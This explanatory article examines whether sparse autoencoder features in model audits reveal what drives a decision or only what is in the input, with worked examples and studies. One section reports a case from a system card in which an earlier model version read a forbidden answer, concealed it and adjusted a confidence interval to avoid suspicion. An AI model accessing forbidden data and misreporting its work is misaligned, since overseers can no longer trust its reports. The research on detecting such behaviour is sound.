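# Sparse autoencoder features in model audits: do they show what drives a decision or what is in the input?

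## What a sparse autoencoder shows and what an audit needs to know

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts the long vector that the language model computes at one point in a text into a short list of active features. A person can describe most of these features in a few words, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "security flaws in computer code". SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts.

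When a model turns down a loan applicant or conceals something from its user, an auditor can look up which sparse autoencoder features were active at that moment and try to infer the reason. But the model's internal state also contains a lot of information that doesn't affect the decision, much of it from the prompt. The active features may therefore explain the decision, or they may only describe the situation in which the model made it.

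### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, and later layers work from these vectors alone. The model then turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Treating each number in an activation as a neuron and looking for what makes it large mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

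The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks that had only two dimensions to represent five properties. The network represented only the two most important properties when all five occurred often, but it represented more when each was rare, using directions that were no longer at right angles. With such directions, one property also produces a weak signal along the directions of others, but this interference is infrequent because rare properties seldom occur together.

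Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one input. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even without superposition, and the group gave up on building models with readable neurons and turned to finding readable directions in existing models.

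### How the autoencoder works

Let **x** be an activation of *D* numbers. An SAE has *F* features, normally many more than *D*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the first half of the network, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

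Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is the fixed direction of feature *i*, **c** is a constant offset, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over very many activations:

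$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on every active feature in proportion to its strength. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE with no penalty could rebuild its input without separating anything. A larger λ gives shorter lists of active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each token.

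Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The SAE's training loss does not measure what the language model goes on to do. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. For an auditor it is also a drawback, because a property that accounts for much of the activation gets a feature whether or not any decision depends on it, while the SAE may fail to reconstruct a weak signal that determines the decision.

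### Where the labels come from

An SAE outputs numbers, and its features are labeled afterward. The standard procedure is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which each feature is strongest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. A person or another language model then writes down what the passages have in common. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version, in which a model compares texts with high values to texts with low ones and names the concept that the high-value texts share. To score the label, a model marks new texts for that concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual strengths.

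Labels of this kind are most accurate for a feature's strongest activations. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist sights. Automatic labels can also be plainly wrong, so *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the small model GPT-2, advises anyone repeating the work to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly.

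Even an accurate label of this sort tells the auditor what activates a feature but not how the feature then affects the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition and pushes the model towards the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They tested labels by amplifying one feature at a time and having a judge model choose which of three sets of generated texts fitted the label. For one group of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2, the judge chose the right set 49% of the time with labels written from activating passages, compared with 33% for guessing. With labels written from the words a feature promotes, it chose correctly 55 to 57% of the time.

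*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two roles separately. A feature's input score is high when the tokens that activate it match the tokens its direction points to in the model's vocabulary. Its output score is high when amplifying the feature makes those same tokens more likely to come next. In Gemma 2, a layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair. Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, features in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between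 scored low on both. Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in the middle layers, so neither score establishes the role of the features an auditor is most likely to care about.

### One readout, from prompt to inference

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, contains a readout from an earlier version of the model. The model's instructions barred it from reading database records that held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. The model submitted this value without mentioning the leak. It also widened the confidence interval around the value, reasoning in its written text that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

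Every token of such a transcript has an activation, which the SAE turns into a list of features with strengths and labels. The auditors went through the transcript and drew their inferences from what was active at each point:

| Moment in the transcript | Labels of active features | What the auditors inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the broad query | Nothing concerning | The leak was a genuine accident |
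| The answer appears | Cheating; possessing privileged information; "point of no return" | The model registered that it could not undo seeing the answer |
| The model reasons that its actions were unintentional | Theft rationalization; "just following orders" | The model treated this as a somewhat disingenuous excuse |
| The model sets the width of the interval | Avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation | The model was covering up |

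The right-hand column goes well beyond the middle one. If the label is sound, it is close to an observation that the activation held something to do with avoiding suspicion, but saying that a motive of avoiding suspicion produced the wider interval is a claim about cause. Anthropic's auditors also used an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences. Its output supported the same interpretation, but it reads the same activations, so it doesn't establish the cause either. The case for concealment is strong here mainly because the model wrote out its reasoning. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes two training episodes in which features suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader it never mentioned, and states that it did not test whether this had any causal effect on the output.

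The first row's inference from an inactive feature also needs care. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that an inactive feature does not necessarily mean the information is absent, because dictionaries sometimes split one concept across several features or absorb it into a more specialised one.

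### What the feature might be tracking

Take the "avoiding suspicion" feature in the last row. There are at least four things it could be tracking.

The feature's activation could reflect the input. By the time the model set the interval, the text already contained its own remark about looking implausible, and a model's earlier words are part of the input to its next step. A feature that responds to talk of suspicion would activate for that reason alone, as it would on a page of a detective novel.

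The feature could belong to the task representation, the part of the activation that encodes the kind of task, topic or format in the input. Here, it would encode something like "data analysis with a forbidden source". Such a feature would be just as active in a model that then reported the leak.

It could be a decision variable, which is an internal quantity that differs between concealing and disclosing and causes the model to do one or the other.

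An active feature could also reflect the text the model is about to write. Just before a model writes a phrase, its activations must carry information about that phrase, even if the model made the underlying choice a hundred tokens earlier.

These ambiguities arise in real studies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal state, on SAE features of models that can call software tools. The strongest features in a probe that predicted how risky a tool call was concerned authentication, accounts and credentials, and the paper concludes that the probe was reading cues from the surrounding context. Until someone shows that the model acts on these features, they are evidence only of what is in the input. Another probe predicted whether the model would need a tool, and 13 of its top 20 features in the model GPT-OSS were in one late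 layer. The paper takes this as a sign that the model encodes the decision at a late stage. That may be right, but Arad and colleagues also found features in late layers that promote the next tokens, and a feature that only promotes the opening words of a tool call would appear in the same place.

A quantity counts as a decision variable if it varies with the model's choice while the task stays fixed, and if changing it changes the choice.

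Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, all in the same template. A feature labelled "loan application" will be active on every one of them, so it fails the first part because it does not differ between approvals and refusals. It might still pass the second, because removing it could disrupt the model's processing of the task enough to change its answers. A test by intervention alone can therefore mislead. Now suppose a feature for certain postcodes is active mostly on refusals, so it passes the first part. It fails the second if neither suppressing the feature (ablation) nor adding it to applications that lacked it (steering) changes the model's decisions. The likely explanation is then that applicants from those postcodes differ in something else the model uses, such as income.

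If the refusals do change, the postcode is both a decision variable and a property of the input. Almost everything a model bases a decision on comes from the prompt, so an auditor gains nothing by discarding every feature that describes the prompt. In this example, the postcode is what a discrimination audit is meant to find. The auditor needs to know which input properties the model uses, but the list of active features looks the same whether the model uses a property or only represents it.

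Researchers who built these tools have made similar points. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. In an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help steer the sentiment of what a model writes, or mediate the model's own judgement of sentiment, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another.

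### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

The problem is older than SAEs. In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes on language models to find out what the models had learned about grammar, and many took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model used the property the probe predicted.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) challenged the first half of that reasoning in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that a good score may come from the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. No language model can have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. When they probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and a linear probe 97.2%. On the random tags, the two scored 92.8% and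 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear probe, so the first probe's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the second's, even though the two are nearly identical.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but objects to this one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best way to solve the task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it little like language. The objection is fair, but it doesn't address the larger problem that even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present.

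*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) addressed that gap by deleting information from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and measuring how its predictions changed. The method trains a linear probe for a property, projects the activations to remove the direction the probe relied on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The edited activations then go to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

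| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

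A probe can detect fairly accurately where phrases begin, but BERT's word predictions at this stage do not depend on that information at all. Part of speech is about as easy to decode, and removing it makes the predictions far worse. Across the six properties in the experiment, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was close to zero, at about 0.09.

Removing dependency information caused the largest drop, but the control column shows that removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so little of the drop is due to the loss of dependency information itself. Elazar and colleagues also note that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and not after that, so a finding that information goes unused applies only to the part of the network tested. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can learn linguistic properties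 even when their task does not require them.

Like a probe, an SAE feature can show that information is present in an activation without showing that the model uses it. The feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a cut-off at zero, and it differs from a probe only in that nobody chose in advance what it would detect. This appeals to auditors, and Peng and colleagues, who propose auditing as one use of SAEs, argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to specify. But the model may not use a feature found this way, as with BERT's phrase boundaries. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports SAE features that a probe relies on but that can be removed without changing the model's answer.

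### Measuring how closely a feature follows a behaviour

Two statistics measure how well a feature separates cases in which a model did something from cases in which it did not. Both are relevant only to the first part of the test.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

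A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score used to rank passages can be one feature's strength or a combination of several. For example, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) picks one or five features from an SAE that may have 65,536 features, and measures how well they rank passages in which a product can be reverse-engineered above passages in which it cannot.

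Ties matter a good deal for the AUC of SAE features, because most features are off most of the time. A feature that fires on 30% of positive cases and no negative ones has an AUC of 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65, which looks mediocre even though every case it fires on is positive.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{1}-\bar{s}_{0}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

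By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71 and a *d* of 2 to about 0.92. Feature strengths rarely follow such curves because many are zero and a few are large, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

Neither figure measures what the model would have done if the feature had been different, and any imbalance in the set of cases affects both. If every refused loan application in a sample came on the longer of two forms and every approved one on the shorter, a feature that fires only on the longer form would reach an AUC of 1 even if it played no part in any refusal.

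## Choosing an autoencoder and what its training discards

An auditor can compute an AUC or an effect size only for a feature that exists in the dictionary. The training loss does not include the model's output, so whether the dictionary has a feature for a property depends on how strongly and how often that property appears in the activations.

### How the penalty treats a weak signal

Suppose the bank's model represents the topic of the text along one direction and its leaning towards refusal along another, at right angles to the first. On one token the topic has a strength of 10 and the decision a strength of 0.5. The SAE has one feature for each direction, both of length 1, and the penalty λ is 2. Because the directions are at right angles, each feature contributes a separate term to the loss. For a true strength *s* and a feature strength *f*, that term is

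$$(s-f)^2+\lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = *s* − λ/2. A feature's strength can't be negative, so the best value is

$$f^{*}=\max\left(0,\; s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The autoencoder therefore sets the topic feature to 9 and the decision feature to 0. Omitting the decision adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error, while representing it in full would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the penalty. The total squared error is about 1.2% of the activation's squared length, so the reconstruction looks excellent.

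Now suppose later layers multiply the decision direction by 20 and leave the topic direction unchanged, so the decision affects the model's output as much as the topic does. The SAE's loss has no term for later layers, so the best code stays the same. The auditor still sees "loan application" and nothing about refusal.

When there are more properties than features, training also favours the common properties. On each token where a property occurs with a strength *s* above λ/2, having a feature for it lowers the loss by (*s* − λ/2)². With λ = 2 and a strength of 3, the reduction is 4. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.04 if the property occurs on one token in 100, and 0.00004 if it occurs on one in 100,000.

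An SAE that keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token has no penalty that shrinks their strengths, but it drops a decision feature that is not among those *k*. Strengths can also shrink without a penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE and could guarantee full recovery only when the true features are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two share a second dimension and mostly cancel because they point in opposite directions. The SAE's best solution gives the three features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so an auditor who sorted them by strength would start with the one whose true strength is lowest. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that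 several features share.

### How many known features an SAE recovers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what training discards by building artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together for each sample. The SAEs were the right size for the task, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. A true feature counted as well recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

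The test covered four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each sample, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges the dictionary in a hierarchy. In the more realistic version of the test, some features occurred about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

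Rarity is not the only reason autoencoders miss features. When every feature occurred equally often, once in 160 samples, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only 3 of 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features in each sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

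These artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike those in a real model. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active features, its average similarity to them was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage did not carry over to the group's tests on real language models, so these benchmarks alone don't show that an auditor should choose it.

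### Scores that random directions can also reach

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would do on these tests if training could not properly learn its features. They made three crippled versions:

- The **frozen decoder** has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
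- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point.
- The **frozen encoder** has random weights for detecting features, and learns only the thresholds and the directions.

The main experiments used layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The interpretability test gave a language model each feature's automatically generated label and scored how well it predicted which of 100 passages activated the feature. The probing test measured how well the best one or five features identified a concept such as sentiment or profession. The causal editing test replaced feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model changed its answer about the country but still gave French as the language.

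The BatchTopK results, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this relies on choosing the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on single-feature probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so it would be fairer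 to say that the baselines come close.

Even so, the gaps are small for SAEs whose directions are random or nearly random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

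The editing test also gives a score of about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, because it averages how well an edit changes the target and how well it leaves everything else alone. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen version still has a trained encoder, which makes the interpretability result less surprising. A label written from activating passages describes what the encoder detects. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. But ablation and steering both use the feature's direction, and a good label score is no evidence that the model uses that direction.

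Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several random seeds, and comparing the SAE with the baselines on each test separately. An auditor using someone else's SAE can at least check whether its published scores include this comparison.

### Features of the dataset and features of the model

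Besides missing features that the model has, an SAE may learn features that the model doesn't have. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim's post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, a language model trains on a large collection of text with Wikipedia removed. A researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations while it reads text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax because such a feature helps to compress the activations, even though nothing in the model's training favored a separate direction for that syntax.

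In another of his examples, which is closer to an audit, an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk might learn a feature that looks like "strategic deception". The model may have no such variable. Its deception may come from a broader variable for power dynamics, which happens to produce similar activations whenever deception occurs in these games. A monitor built on the feature would then work in the games but miss deception that comes from the same variable elsewhere.

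Heimersheim describes this as a worry, not a finding. He objects to features that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training data, not to an SAE missing a concept that was absent from that data. Training the SAE on the same text as the model would not fully solve the problem, since a concept can be common there without the model using it. He suggests a test in which someone tries to tell five real SAE features from five invented ones with similar properties, without access to the dataset. Korznikov and colleagues cite some evidence that supports his worry, from work in which SAEs found features in language models with random, untrained weights. Such features can only reflect structure in the text and the network's architecture.

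### Training on the model's output

One remedy is to put the model's output into the training loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model on it, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones *y*:

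$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and φ has the role that λ had before. Dropping the refusal signal in the bank example would increase this loss, because later layers amplify the signal and losing it would change the model's predictions.

The loss has a flaw of its own. The SAE can learn directions that produce the right output by a route the original model doesn't take, for instance by triggering a later computation that the model normally uses for something else. In GPT-2 small, SAEs trained this way reproduced later activations much less accurately than ordinary ones. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore added a term for the reconstruction error at all later layers,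 which brought the later activations back in line and made the features similar from one run to the next. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 that distorted the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
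| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active features to preserve the same predictions, so many of its features presumably describe parts of the activation that matter little to the output. The new features scored at least as well on automated tests of interpretability. Training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the computation needed by training normally and adding the output term only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. A small, rank-2 correction to the finished SAE gave more than half of the same benefit, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from fixing one simple, shared error rather than from finding new features. Results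 on tests of the features themselves were mixed. For ReLU SAEs, probing and causal editing improved, but ablating features to remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier worked less well.

Both methods still depend on the training data. Braun and colleagues count a feature as important if it helps to explain the model's behaviour on the training text. A variable that determines the model's decisions on loan applications contributes almost nothing to the average loss over web pages.

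### Rescaling by the output layer

The effect of each direction on the output is easy to calculate at the end of a language model, where the last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible output. This matrix stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error in the second. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) compared SAEs trained on the logits with SAEs trained in coordinates that undo the stretching. ("Readout" here means the output matrix, not a list of active features.) The logits and the rescaled coordinates contain the same information about the model's immediate output, so any difference between the SAEs comes from how training weighs the errors.

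In the bank example, suppose this matrix multiplies the decision by 20. An SAE trained on the logits would receive a decision strength of 10 and reconstruct it as 9. Undoing the stretching would return the strength to 0.5, and the SAE would lose it again.

Undoing it can help in other cases, as Xiao and Wilson showed with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions. When they generated the data before stretching it by factors of up to 100, undoing the stretching raised the average similarity between true and learned directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they used the same matrix but generated the data after the stretching, undoing it lowered the similarity from 0.836, the score for training on the logits, to 0.482. It is better to train in the coordinates where the features were originally sparse, but for a real model nobody knows which those are. Xiao and Wilson built a predictor that picked the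 better option in all 36 synthetic trials. On real models, its forecasts of how well features would detect labels were less accurate than assuming no difference.

They also trained SAEs on three small language models, with three text datasets and two levels of sparsity. Undoing the stretching gave a better reconstruction of the unstretched activation in all 18 settings, and training on the logits gave a better reconstruction of the logits in 17. In a separate comparison on a small set of output labels, longer training cut the difference in logit reconstruction from 0.0198 to 0.0016. The better reconstructions did not yield better detectors, since a single raw coordinate identified the labels more accurately than the best SAE feature in every setting. Auditors therefore have a reason to check which coordinates an SAE was trained in, but the work does not yet provide a rule for choosing them.

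### Layer, token position, width and training data

Most auditors will have to choose among existing SAEs, and a study of web agents shows how hard it can be to tell which choice went wrong. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites by choosing each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model named a page element that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car retailer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

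The researchers applied an existing SAE with 131,072 features, 64 of them active per token, to the last of the model's 28 layers. They took the ten features whose average strength differed most between invented and valid actions, and looked up the token that each one promotes most. Most of these tokens were unrelated to the behaviour. A probe at layer 18 predicted the invented elements with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything, so the model did hold relevant information.

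Aghzal and colleagues blame the training data, because an SAE trained on ordinary text may have no features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal or committing to a strategy. They call for SAEs trained on agents' transcripts. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train such an SAE, so the other choices could also be responsible.

The choice of layer is one possible cause. They chose the last layer because an experiment with corrupted inputs showed the largest effect there on the probability of the word "Search". But the probe's best result before writing came from layer 18, and pushing activations along a probe's direction corrected the most errors at layers 17 and 18. Arad and colleagues found that late features in Gemma 2 mostly promote the next tokens. By the last layer, the model may have been computing the tokens that spell an element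 it had already chosen.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed layer suits every token. The method uses gradients to estimate which layer matters most for each prediction, then trains a single SAE on the selected activations. In a small Llama model, replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction lowered prediction loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. Part of that improvement may come from using the correct next token to choose the layer. An audit could instead choose the layer using the token that expresses the model's decision.

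Token position raises the same difficulty. The study's appendix places the SAE analysis where the model starts to write the element's name, but the main text refers to the list of actions. Either way, the probe could already predict the error by the end of the prompt. Features read after an answer has begun may describe the answer, so the auditor should also read features at the last token before it.

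A wider dictionary can represent rarer properties, but it may also split one property among many narrow features. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every example its own feature. In an audit, a split property would appear as several features with similar directions and labels, each active on only some of the refusals. A wider dictionary also makes it more likely that some feature will separate a few dozen refusals from approvals by chance, so any feature that does so has to be tested on new cases.

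Training data can differ from the audited transcripts in length as well as in subject. Braun and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on passages of one length failed on longer ones, which is a concern for anyone auditing long transcripts. Training on transcripts like those in the audit should help with both problems. But Heimersheim's worry then applies again, because an SAE trained on only one kind of task may learn features that are useful only for compressing that task.

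The auditor can check all four choices by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction on the audit's own prompts and counting how many decisions change. In the bank example, this would reveal that the refusal signal was lost, even though the reconstruction error was only 1.2%. An average over ordinary text could easily hide that loss. If the decisions stay the same, the reconstruction has kept the information they depend on, but that information may be spread over many features. The frozen decoder rebuilt 57% of the variance from random directions, so a signal can survive reconstruction without any one feature representing it.

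## Checking whether a feature only detects words

Even when an SAE preserves every decision the model makes, one of its features may correlate with the behaviour only because it detects a word. If a word occurs mainly in prompts on which the model fails, any feature that detects it will separate failures from successes, whatever the feature's label.

### An audit that found the word "keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, describes a complete, small-scale audit of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The researchers tested the model on a standard task, indirect object identification. Each prompt names two people and stops just before a name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 names, eight places and eight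 objects, such as "a drink", "a book" and "the keys".

GPT-2 small answered 239 of the 300 prompts correctly (79.7%). For every prompt, the researchers averaged the strength of each of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 over the last three tokens, then compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 146 features differed significantly. Feature 17,491 differed most (Cohen's *d* = 2.93), with an average strength of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label concerned cryptographic keys. The researchers first thought that "the keys" activated a cryptography concept, which then interfered with identifying who had received them.

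The feature is active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". GPT-2 small fails on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the other 255. Because the feature is active on all 45, whether or not the model answers correctly, it doesn't distinguish failures from successes among them. It is inactive on the remaining 19 failures and on nearly all the successes, so it can't separate those either, which is why its AUC is only 0.84 despite the very large *d*.

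The researchers then tested their initial interpretation in three ways. First, they ablated the feature at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level on the other 255 prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other prompts did not change. They did not establish whether the damage happens before layer 8, whether several features share the effect, or whether the feature is only a by-product of reading "keys".

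Next they trained a classifier to predict failure from the raw activation, without the SAE. It reached an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for a classifier that used the top 100 features. The feature classifier had a slight advantage, because the ranking that selected its features used all 300 prompts, including those held out for testing. The raw activation already records that the prompt mentions keys, so a classifier can predict these failures without a special feature for cryptography.

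Finally, they ran the audit with five random seeds, each producing a different set of 300 prompts for the same model and SAE. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two runs, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. In the original run these three had *d* values of 2.90, 2.78 and 2.89, so a small change in the prompts was enough to reorder them. Several features probably respond to "the keys". That would also make the ablation less informative, because removing one leaves the others in place. Ablating them together would have been a stronger test.

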